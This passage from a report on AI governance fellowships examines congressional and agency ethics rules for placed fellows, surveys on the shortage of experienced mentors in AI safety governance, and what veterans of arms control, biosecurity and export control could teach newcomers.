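| Who chooses the fellow | Horizon, then the host | TechCongress, then the host | The society, then the host |

The senior TechCongress stipend rose from $96,720 for 2026, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. TechCongress includes the optional extensions in the 11- and 13-month lengths it gives for its fellowships.

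### Daily work and disagreements

TechCongress fellows report directly to a senior staffer, such as the legislative director of a member's office or the staff director of a committee, according to a TechCongress posting (2026). Many spend their days reading bills, following the news, meeting interest groups and advising colleagues on technology. Some have helped organize hearings. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a bill passed, and judges success mostly by what they learn and whether they know where they want to work next.

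Fellows placed in government often know more about their subject than their supervisors do, whereas in a research fellowship the supervisor usually knows more. A legislative director may know how to get an amendment to a vote but be unable to tell whether the fellow has described an AI model correctly. The fellow then has to find someone outside the office to check technical claims. A program's alumni network can help with general questions, but not with the office's private plans.

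When the program and the host office disagree about the work, the host decides. For example, if Horizon has taught a fellow to set out several options in a memo, but a senator's legislative director wants a single recommendation on one page, the fellow should write the single page. The fellow may learn more about the senator from doing so than from the training.

It is more serious if a short-staffed office gives an AI expert nothing but mail about taxes and veterans' benefits. The program cannot reassign the fellow, but it can remind the office of what they discussed at the start. Ethics rules support the program, since both chambers allow fellowships only if they mainly serve the fellow's education. But in the Senate, the supervising senator judges whether a fellowship meets this test (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021), so the office judges its own conduct. The program could help the fellow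 move or stop paying for the placement, but it may want to send that office another fellow next year.

A fellow's outside adviser may think a senator's bill is bad. The fellow can raise the objection with a supervisor but, if the office goes ahead, has to help with the bill or leave. A program that pressed its fellow to change the bill would be using the placement for its own ends. POGO, which sends fellows to Congress, therefore allows its staff to discuss only employment matters with them, such as pay and administrative details. This protects the office's independence, but it also prevents POGO from mentoring fellows on the substance of their work.

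### Fellows in the House

In 1977, the House adopted a rule against private support for its official work. The commission that proposed the rule wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds, according to a 1990 letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). A committee soon extended the ban to donated labor, because a free employee is worth as much to an office as the money to hire one.

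Fellowships are an exception. A House office may accept a fellow paid by someone else if the program mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their own fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a program that places fellows in their own office.

The House Ethics Committee also tells offices not to give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, the Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while a drug company continues to pay the scientist, who must not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. An engineer on leave from an AI company could presumably explain to a House committee how companies test models, but could not draft an exemption that would save the employer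 money.

Two criminal statutes, sections 203 and 205 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, also bar fellows from representing anyone before a federal agency or in a matter in which the government has a direct and substantial interest.

Paid fellows have to follow the House code of conduct, but the House cannot technically enforce its rules against people it does not employ. The manual therefore reminds members that they may be responsible for what a fellow does in their name, and recommends that they get the fellow to agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. Fellows are not allowed to have House business cards, because a card would suggest that the House employs them.

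### Fellows in the Senate

The Senate has more formal controls. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires a fellow who is paid by an outside source and works full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The Senate then treats the fellow as an employee for the purposes of that code. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much at the start, at the end of each calendar quarter, and when the fellow leaves. A fellowship from mid-July to the following mid-July would need six reports.

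The rules are less clear about which subjects a fellow must avoid. The Senate Ethics Manual, as POGO quotes it, bars work on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that provides the money. In its current answers to common questions, the Senate Ethics Committee uses "entity" instead, which would include a nonprofit. For example, the committee says that a fellow whose sponsor is interested in tax policy for small businesses may not work on that policy. It adds that the restriction may rule out some offices altogether.

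Read literally, this rule would stop a fellow from working on AI if the sponsor is interested in AI policy. But Horizon and TechCongress, which exist to place technology experts in policy jobs, have both placed fellows with Senate offices or committees, so the Senate seems to apply the rule more narrowly in practice. A sponsor that takes no position on bills has a stronger case for this narrower reading than one that lobbies, although critics of Horizon's funders doubt that this distinction is enough.

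Fellows may also have to sell some of their investments. Senate committee staff who earn more than $25,000 a year and work more than 90 days must sell substantial holdings that the committee's actions may directly affect. The code also covers long-serving fellows, so someone who leaves an AI company with a large block of shares should ask the ethics committee about those shares before accepting a committee placement.

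POGO compared AAAS's alumni directory with the Senate's files and found that offices and fellows had often not filed the required paperwork. Of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, only 30 percent had both forms on file. The rate rose to 50 percent in the last year of that period, when there were 26 placements. About 14 percent of the reports the Senate received from April 2016 to July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's income. These figures predate Horizon's first placements. The House had no disclosure system for POGO to examine.

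POGO also described a fellow whom the American Nuclear Society had paid $60,000. The fellow worked on a 2016 Senate energy bill that would have let companies test experimental reactors at federal sites. The society lobbied for related legislation and endorsed the bill. POGO considered this an apparent conflict of interest but did not claim that the society had deliberately used the fellow to influence the bill. The society said it complied with all ethics rules. The case is typical of a wider problem, because fellows are often most useful on the subject that matters most to their sponsor.

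### Fellows in executive agencies

A nonprofit can lend an employee to an executive agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act's text does not extend this to congressional offices, although people sometimes describe it as doing so. The regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* list the bodies that count as a "Federal agency", including executive agencies, federal courts and a few institutions that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 3371* has essentially the same list.

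Neither text mentions House or Senate offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment rules, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the Library of Congress. Fellows paid by outsiders to work in Congress therefore depend on the exceptions in House and Senate ethics rules. Executive branch employees can also be lent to Congress, but according to the House manual, the law authorizes this only for committees, not for members' personal offices.

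An assignment under the Act can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as research, advice or training to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency checks this using the nonprofit's founding documents, bylaws and tax status. The agency, the nonprofit and the employee then sign a written agreement.

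Two of OPM's conditions fit placement fellowships poorly. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* requires the person to have worked for the home organization for at least 90 days in a career position, which is awkward for a program that hires people only to place them, so some fellows may need a different legal route. OPM also warns agencies not to use the Act to help people change careers and says they should not offer permanent appointments to the people they borrow, but Horizon advertises its fellowship as a way to start a career in public service.

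The agreement partly protects the fellow's learning. OPM asks agencies to write down the goals of the assignment, how they will achieve them, who will supervise the fellow and how the home organization will use the new skills afterward. A fellow could ask for the name of the official who will review their drafts. Congress requires no comparable document about supervision.

The program also has more formal power here than it has in Congress. Either organization can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the home organization. So a program can withdraw a fellow it thinks the agency is misusing, but the agency can also send the fellow home when its priorities change.

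Borrowed staff must follow many of the same conflict-of-interest laws as federal employees. Under section 208 of title 18, they may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or their home organization has a financial interest. A fellow with shares in a chip company should not work on rules about chip exports, for example. Section 209 restricts outside pay for government work, but OPM's guidance allows the home organization to keep paying someone it lends, so the agreement needs to state who pays for what. OPM has stated since 2022 that borrowed staff may lead projects and assign tasks but may not rate federal employees' performance or discipline them.

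### What auditors found

An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) prompted that clarification. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined use of the Act at the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA. Borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of these agencies' civilian workforce in each year from 2016 to 2020. All four agencies had procedures to check candidates' eligibility, technical qualifications, security and conflicts of interest.

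GAO found that OPM did not know how often agencies across the government used the Act, and recommended that OPM collect complete data. OPM objected, partly because of the extra reporting, and nothing had changed by May 2024. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not accurately count how many of its people were on assignments under the Act at a given time. In 2017, the National Science Foundation's inspector general called for better controls on conflicts of interest.

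The full GAO report draws on 53 agreements, a sample not designed to represent the whole government. It covers recordkeeping, costs and vetting, but not how well agencies supervised borrowed staff from day to day or whether those staff learned anything. It therefore can't show whether executive agencies are good hosts for newcomers.

### Federal staffing changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, and the workforce shrank over the following year. There appears to be no public count of the fellowship placements that agencies canceled or added as a result.

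The closest evidence comes from a scheme that lets federal cybersecurity employees spend 6 to 12 months at another agency. According to GAO, it has "effectively been halted" because of a lack of resources and shifting government-wide priorities. Fellows paid by outside organizations may have fared differently. Horizon was still recruiting for executive branch placements in summer 2026, and its rapid program served only the executive branch.

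The Act may have made borrowed staff more attractive during the freeze. People on loan usually remain employees of their home organization, which can pay their whole salary, so an agency may be able to get help without filling a federal job. OPM warns agencies not to use the Act to get around staffing limits. But even an agency that follows this advice may have lost the experienced officials who would have taught a fellow how the agency works, so counting placements could understate the harm to mentorship.

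### Leaving the office

Halfway through the fellowship, TechCongress brings each cohort together to discuss finding a job, and it later offers up to three sessions with a career coach. For some fellows, the host office matters more than this help because it can hire them. The nuclear society's fellow, for example, later joined the staff of the Senate committee that hosted them.

People who work full-time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a calendar year, including unpaid interns, are barred during the following year from lobbying the senator they worked for. The Senate Ethics Committee defines lobbying to include any spoken or written attempt to influence a bill or hearing, so a former fellow who takes an advocacy job should get advice before contacting their old boss about an AI bill.

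Stricter limits apply to Senate employees paid $130,500 or more. Horizon's standard salary for 2027 is $500 below that amount, but a fellow would exceed it if the Senate also counted the $17,000 benefits stipend.

### Few hosts with AI expertise

Committee staff would be natural mentors for a fellow who works on AI because they specialize in a subject, but there are far fewer of them than there used to be. House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the drop came in 1995, when the number fell to 1,258 after Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker following the 1994 election, had promised to cut committee staff by a third.

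These totals cover every subject from farming to defense, so they do not measure expertise in AI. But they help explain why a committee may welcome a fellow it does not have to pay, yet have little time to teach them.

In October 2026, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...* that no House member appeared to employ anyone in a personal office who worked only on AI. Most offices assign AI issues to a staffer who also handles several other subjects. That person relies on briefings from committee staff and adapts them to the member's priorities.

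Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to be the first exception. The fellow will work only on AI, alongside the staffer who already covers it, during the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran wanted expertise in AI, policy research or national security. He had introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had cosponsored another on developers' ability to shut models down.

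A dedicated fellow should be especially useful to Moran because he does not sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills. His party is also about to lose control of the House, and the majority hires most committee staff. The fellow will have a sponsor already interested in AI, but may have no colleague in the office who can check technical work.

The rules that apply to a fellow depend on who pays the salary, not on the title "fellow". If Moran's office pays it from its official budget, the House will treat the fellow as an employee. If an outside organization pays, the office may not give the fellow work that benefits that organization, and Moran may not raise the money.

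### Hiring experts instead

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees technology fellowships as broadly positive but also as a sign of weakness. In an interview with Transformer, he asked why Congress depends on the private technology sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

Congress once had such experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created by law in 1972 and closed in 1995. The office produced about 750 reports for congressional committees under a politically balanced board of legislators. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) called for Congress to rebuild the office and noted that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes presidential power.

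Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, argues for more committee staff. When a House subcommittee investigated Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, staff collected nearly 1.3 million documents and conducted more than 240 interviews. The investigation took 16 months, so someone on a twelve-month fellowship could have worked on only part of it.

Permanent experts would also help future fellows. Someone who has worked on five AI bills can tell a newcomer what went wrong with the earlier ones, while a fellow who leaves after a year takes that knowledge with them. Congress would also no longer have to ask whether a sponsor's interests had influenced the advice it received.

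The main obstacles are pay and politics. AI companies offer salaries Congress can't match, and voters often think Congress already has too many staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. By comparison, a full year's base pay at the standard salary for all 35 members of Horizon's 2026 cohort would have been about $4 million, none of it from Congress's budget.

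In-house expertise may not last either, since Congress abolished the old office and cut a third of House committee staff within about a year. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, so permanent staff would still benefit from colleagues who had recently worked on the technology. Congress could have a small group of permanent experts supervise a changing group of fellows. At present it borrows many skills through fellows but has too few people to supervise them.

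### Britain and Brussels

The British government has fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector on year-long secondments, after which they expect to return to their employer. This resembles a loan under the American Act more than a Horizon fellowship, whose members hope to stay in policy. Because they have a job to return to, secondees have less need to please the host, but they may be reluctant to recommend rules that would hurt their employer. Britain has also made it easier to hire experts directly by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

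Talos, a European fellowship for people entering AI policy, has combined online study and a stay in Brussels with placements of several months, mainly at think tanks. A think tank can take a fellow paid by an outside organization without having to follow the rules that govern a legislator's office, and its researchers may have more time to comment on drafts. But the fellow sees European lawmaking mostly from the outside, and depends on the think tank's contacts to learn why officials accepted or rejected a proposal.

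## Interviews and surveys on the shortage of mentors

People who run AI safety programs often say the field has too few experienced mentors, but the interviews behind this claim are mostly about technical research. In governance, employers report struggling to find people with government experience, and the shortage of mentors is largely an inference from that.

### The main review

Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest public review of the question and is based on material collected in late April 2026. It covers technical research, governance, operations, grantmaking and leadership separately, and reports a shortage of mentors only in technical research. Junior researchers in that field need support from senior ones, who are hard to find, and research managers are particularly scarce.

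Żurek writes that AI governance employers want to hire experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy skills. These people could also mentor newcomers, but Żurek does not report that programs had trouble recruiting them as mentors.

Żurek is least certain about governance because there is "close to zero" public information on what governance organizations need. The evidence of demand for political operators comes from unpublished data, so readers can't check how many employers took part or what they were asked. Żurek had also been involved in AI safety for only four months and sought comments from more experienced people to make up for it.

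### Technical mentors and government experience

The best evidence on technical mentors comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations lacked senior people who could supervise, even when they had money to hire. Each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors before quality fell, though Teichman gives no number. Organizations therefore hired people who already needed little supervision.

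Teichman's opening summary extends this finding to AI safety organizations in general, but the detailed findings limit it to technical ones. Teichman conducted fewer interviews about governance, where the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy is made. Teichman concluded that newcomers need mentorships and internships in government to learn this, and considered work inside a real policy process far more valuable than an isolated policy project. This supports having more mentors in government, but the interviews did not measure how many there are.

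BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar conversations with managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently. The policy lead in BlueDot's composite sketch has worked directly with government, has a strong network and can turn technical research into clear memos. Such a person would also make a good mentor, so fellowships may be competing with employers for the same people. BlueDot does not say how many of the managers worked in policy, and the article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course.

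Barnes (2025) describes a larger survey, of 38 people running AI safety organizations, in the newsletter *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. Another version of the newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, reports that people with policy experience were among the hardest to find, as were European citizens who know about AI. But Barnes concluded from the answers that one to three years of policy experience is plenty for a newcomer to be useful. If so, the shortage of job candidates with policy experience could ease fairly soon. The shortage of mentors would last longer, because someone with two years in Washington may never have seen a bill fail in one Congress and return in the next.

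*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) contains the one direct report of a governance organization held back by a lack of supervision. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, told Clarke in 2023 that it had recently hired a research manager and that not having one had previously limited its growth.

### Experienced professionals who try to enter

Ismaili is helping to launch GenerAISts, a project on the shortage of "generalists" in AI safety, a label that covers operations staff and research managers. The team approached about 20 organizations for a first round of interviews. It got seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most of these responses came from governance organizations and organizations that train or recruit people for the field.

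These employers had plenty of motivated junior candidates but too few senior professionals with years of practice in areas such as management and policy. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. One argued that research managers need a background close to research, while another argued that seniority matters more.

The second round added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with organization leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields including law, policy and government. One had gone through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three organizations said they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field.

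In a comment on the second round, a public health specialist who had worked mainly in government recalled several people in AI safety saying that former government employees were too rigid for the work. Yet Teichman's interviewees found that governance candidates lacked government experience. The field may therefore be worsening its shortage by turning such people away.

The sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants, because most of the professionals came forward after the first round's results appeared. The interviewers were also trying to move into AI safety, and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a gap. Neither round measured how many mentors there are or how much time they have.

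### An estimate of supervisor hours

A rough calculation shows how much supervision the fellowships need. It assumes that 500 fellows a year, in the middle of Żurek's range, each spend 12 weeks with one supervisor and meet for one to two hours a week. That is the standard arrangement offered by a RAND policy specialist, according to MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald*. Each fellow then needs 12 to 24 hours, and the total is

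500 × 12 × 1 = 6,000 hours to 500 × 12 × 2 = 12,000 hours a year.

If a full-time job is 1,800 hours a year, this equals the work of three to seven people. Giving each supervisor more fellows reduces the number of supervisors and increases the load on each, but the total hours stay the same as long as every fellow has separate meetings.

| Fellows per supervisor at a time | Supervisors needed if each takes one cohort a year | Supervisors needed if each takes two | Weekly meeting hours per supervisor |
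|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 250 | 125 | 2–4 |
| 3 | 167 | 84 | 3–6 |

MATS is close to the first row. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, most of them in technical research, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

The estimate leaves out the time supervisors spend reading drafts. One extra hour a week per fellow would add 6,000 hours a year. On the other hand, several programs last only ten weeks, and some of the 500 are placed fellows who get most of their guidance from a host office.

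The supply of experienced people is harder to estimate. McAleese estimated that there were about 100 non-technical AI safety staff in 2022. If all of them were still in the field and willing to supervise, each would have to take five fellows a year and spend 60 to 120 hours meeting with them, or 3 to 7 percent of a working year.

The calculation suggests that total hours are a smaller problem than finding the right person for each fellow. Even this small group could in theory supervise everyone, but an expert on American chip exports is little help to a fellow working on European product law. Some of the 100 will also have left or will not want to supervise, though McAleese did not count experienced officials, who could supervise too.

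### Why experienced supervisors are scarce

The simplest cause of the shortage is that the field is young. BlueDot notes that relatively few people have five or more years of direct experience in AI safety. Someone who joined a governance organization in 2023 may now be one of its senior staff without having seen an AI law go from first draft to enforcement.

Governments and AI companies also compete for experienced people. BlueDot describes the organizations it spoke to as small, with salaries that can't match those of big technology companies. No one appears to have counted the potential mentors who have left think tanks for companies or government. A researcher who joins an agency may still be able to supervise a fellow placed there, but may no longer be free to discuss current work with a fellow outside it.

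MATS had trouble recruiting governance mentors for summer 2023. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Ryan Kidd of MATS listed seven people the program had offered to support as mentors, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only two joined. Kidd did not say why the others declined, but people in such demand have many other uses for the hour or two a week that mentoring would take.

Supervisors may also get too little credit. Żurek argues that AI safety rewards researchers more than people who lead organizations, even though leaders carry more risk and responsibility. Żurek doesn't apply this to supervision, but supervisors probably face a similar incentive. A senior researcher gets credit for a report published under their own name, while the benefit of improving a fellow's work may take years to show.

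Geography and nationality divide the supply of mentors further, because many policy jobs are tied to one capital or open only to citizens. A mentor in Washington can advise a fellow in Brussels by video call, but won't know which European Commission official to approach. Employers had difficulty finding European citizens who know about AI, which suggests that the mentor shortage may be worse in Brussels.

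Fellowships may also fail to attract people who could become mentors soon after joining. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to expect established professionals to quit their jobs and take a large pay cut for a three-month program that doesn't guarantee work afterward. This is an opinion about AI safety in general, but it plausibly applies to governance, where a former senior official could contribute from the first week. Programs could avoid the problem by recruiting such people directly as mentors, including from older policy fields.

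### Funding, jobs or suitable applicants

If a lack of mentors limits the size of fellowships, programs would fill every place and turn away applicants they consider good enough. GovAI said in 2023 that it was rejecting promising applicants, which fits this explanation. But Żurek found that at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plentiful applications, and suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met basic requirements.

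A program can have empty places and still be short of mentors, because it may have a desk and a stipend for a fellow but nobody who knows the fellow's subject. Mentors with little time may also be more selective. One mentor on MATS's *Policy and Governance* page asks for people who can work "independently and autonomously" and complete a research project from start to finish. An applicant who needs more help could be rejected even if the mentor has room for another fellow. Żurek does not say which fellowships had spare places or why, so the finding fits both explanations.

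In summer 2023, the two governance mentors who joined MATS reviewed the applicants, and one took three fellows while the other took none. This is weak evidence that suitable applicants were scarce, but it may also reflect the second mentor's standards.

Selection figures from MATS for summer 2026 are more recent but also hard to interpret. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 201 reached mentor review. Mentors ranked 30 of these, and 17 received offers. The other 13 were good enough to rank but did not get an offer, which suggests that places were limited. But applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 30 may have been ranked only by technical mentors. Mentors may also have ranked only about as many people as they could take.

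Money has sometimes been a limit. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post in May 2023, Peter Wildeford said Rethink Priorities could not run its fellowship that year because of limited capacity and finances. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to EA causes, had collapsed some months earlier. But he thought the lack of permanent jobs after a fellowship was a bigger problem. If so, adding mentors would mostly produce more trained people without work.

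Teichman's more recent interviews suggest that money alone would not solve the problem in technical research. The exceptions were some large organizations that had the capacity to take on more people but could not get internal approval for new posts. No comparable interviews cover governance.

Programs can find mentors quickly if they accept less experienced ones. SPAR, a part-time remote program for research on AI safety and governance, offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 in spring 2026. These totals cover all subjects, so the number of governance projects may have grown more slowly. According to its call for mentors, SPAR expects most mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, accepts former GovAI fellows and does not require mentoring experience. This approach develops research taste more than policy judgment, because a recent fellow can help a newcomer narrow a research question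 but is unlikely to know how a committee chair will react to a proposal.

Some newcomers would accept even less supervision. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had completed at least four unpaid internships that had little to do with AI governance and provided no substantial mentorship. They would have preferred a governance internship with almost no mentor, and proposed that more than 15 interns and junior researchers could work under less than one full-time experienced researcher, relying on feedback from one another. This arrangement seems untested in AI governance, and the interns might all share the same mistaken idea of how an agency works.

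The time that established governance staff spend on mentoring would be easy to measure directly. One person working on training for the field proposed a very short survey on how many hours a month they give to it, but no results appear to exist. The survey could also cover how many more hours they would give if they were paid, which would help to separate a shortage of mentors from a shortage of money.

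## Recruiting mentors from arms control, biosecurity and technology policy

AI governance has few veterans, but officials in older fields have seen treaties and regulations take effect and sometimes collapse. How much they could teach as mentors depends on how closely the problems they worked on resemble those in AI governance.

The best-studied comparison for AI governance is with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies do much of the development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since researchers can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. By that standard, a good mentor from an older field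 knows which of its methods would not work for AI.

### Arms control: verification and negotiation

An arms control veteran can teach a newcomer to ask how anyone would check that a promise is being kept. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 inside an SS-25's canister. American inspectors could tell the two apart without opening the canister or seeing the missile's design. They could measure the neutrons coming from the canister, which would differ because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

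A mentor could set a similar problem for a fellow who proposes an international limit on large AI training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's declarations about its nuclear material are both correct and complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts for AI. The fellow would have to explain how an inspector could tell what a declared data center is doing, and how anyone would find an undeclared one. The same paper mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes "challenge inspections" but that no country has used them, so a newcomer who had read only the treaty would probably overestimate that power.

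Veterans also know how proposals look to the other side in a negotiation. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A former negotiator would ask the fellow early on what China would gain from signing.

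Few people have this experience, and there are now fewer chances to gain it. According to IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026), Mike Albertson, a former federal employee, took part in negotiating New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails most clearly over what inspectors can count. They can count warheads, but a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that someone can copy without removing the original. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's potential harms before they occur. Inspectors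 can count AI chips, however, so an arms control veteran's experience is likely to be more useful for rules on hardware than for rules on models.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found other similarities, such as the need to protect secrets while tracking dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) across a whole country. But Baker expected states to accept less costly verification for AI as long as they gave AI security a low priority. Baker has mentored AI governance fellows, so a fellow can learn some of this history without a veteran, although a veteran can add first-hand memories of it.

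### Biosecurity: oversight of dual-use research

In biology, dual-use research is work that could help people but that someone could also misuse. In 2011, two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then supported publication of revised papers in March 2012. By then the experiments were over and one team had presented its results at a conference. The same month, the government told its funding agencies to review current and proposed research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

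Someone who worked on that policy could teach a newcomer to schedule a review before an irreversible step. If a developer first tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities in the week before publishing its weights, that review comes about as late as the journals' did.

But the government had leverage over the flu researchers because it paid for such work, and it does not pay for most advanced AI development. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also have biosafety officers with well-established duties and training, while safety work at AI companies has no comparable professional tradition. A fellow who proposes a review committee for each AI company would therefore need to explain who would sit on it and who could overrule it.

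Biosecurity veterans can also describe a failure of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective verification system, and the United States rejected one proposed method over concerns about proprietary information, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). AI companies will probably raise the same objection to inspections.

The veterans' field is changing too. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI combined with cloud laboratories, where users run experiments remotely, may leave monitors unsure where to look until risky work is well underway. A mentor who last inspected a laboratory ten years ago may need a fellow's help to understand these changes.

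### Technology policy: export controls

Export control is the field closest to current AI policy, since the American government already restricts exports of AI chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world. The Department of Commerce rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank. An export control veteran could go through the rule with a fellow and ask which parts a new administration might have kept if the old one had issued them separately.

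The daily work of licensing is harder to learn from outside. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report* describes a fellow, Rachelle Austin, who did technical reviews of dual-use export licenses and supported the meetings where agencies decide on them. A former licensing officer could give an AI governance fellow a made-up application to export chips, with a buyer, a stated use and technical specifications, and ask what would justify refusing it.

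Experience with nuclear exports can mislead when a technology has millions of ordinary users. Shaw and colleagues cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology is deeply integrated into both the military and civilian sectors and its uses in each are hard to distinguish. Export controls on chips also don't stop a foreign company from renting them remotely or downloading a published model.

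The National Institute for Public Policy argues that competition in AI is mainly about inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed for. If so, programs focused on American policy may get more immediate help from a licensing officer than from a treaty negotiator, though a fellow working on an agreement with China would still need the negotiator.

### How these fields trained their newcomers

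The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, founded in 1987, places recent graduates full-time with think tanks and advocacy groups in Washington for six to nine months. Fellows choose their host and two mentors, a member of the fellowship's board and a former fellow, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Our Mission*. The board member can advise on the field and the former fellow on the fellowship, and neither assigns the fellow's work. AI governance programs could copy this mentoring arrangement at little cost.

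The Scoville Fellowship has awarded 234 fellowships in 39 years, or about six a year. Its *Impact* page reports that 129 of the first 222 fellows earned graduate degrees and that many got jobs with their hosts. Its *Post Fellowship Careers* page lists only selected alumni, including a deputy assistant secretary of defense and an executive director of the Arms Control Association. There appears to be no published evaluation comparing fellows with similar people who did not receive the fellowship.

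The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity (ELBI) program at Johns Hopkins is for people with a graduate degree, a place in a doctoral program or at least three years' experience. Participants keep their jobs during the part-time, ten-month program, which includes two workshops and a symposium, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. The 2026 class has 25 fellows, chosen from more than 270 applicants. ELBI provides contacts and a broad view of the field, but much less individual supervision than a placement.

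The Defense Department paid for ELBI's first five years. In 2016, Open Philanthropy granted it $2.7 million over three years, or about $33,000 per fellow at the planned class size of 28, although the money also covered alumni events. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, Open Philanthropy based its favorable view on the program's reputation, its opinion of the center and the judgment of its own program officer, an ELBI alumna, and cited no outcome data. It also expected the small pool of biosecurity experts to limit the field's growth, so this older field had a similar shortage.

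The nuclear security fellowship that trained Austin is larger and operates inside government. It gave 65 people year-long placements in 2024–25. About 70 percent of them then took jobs connected to national security, as did about 85 percent of its more than 800 alumni. These rates are high, but applicants usually want such jobs already.

In 2019, N Square, an organization that promotes innovation in the nuclear field, interviewed 72 nuclear professionals in Washington. They described haphazard careers and a lack of management training and mentorship, according to N Square's *The Greater Than Report*. Many early- and mid-career interviewees called the culture toxic. N Square asked what helped as well as what got in the way, but the four main patterns it reported were all obstacles, so the report may understate what worked. The interviews are still a good reason not to assume that a long career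 in arms control makes someone a good mentor.

### Who has moved to AI

Institutions have moved into AI more visibly than individual mentors have. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which William Potter directs, held a conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons in April 2026. More than 100 people attended from government, universities, national laboratories and AI companies, including Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. A second conference is planned for April 2027. These meetings let veterans and AI developers correct each other, but they don't give newcomers regular comments on drafts.

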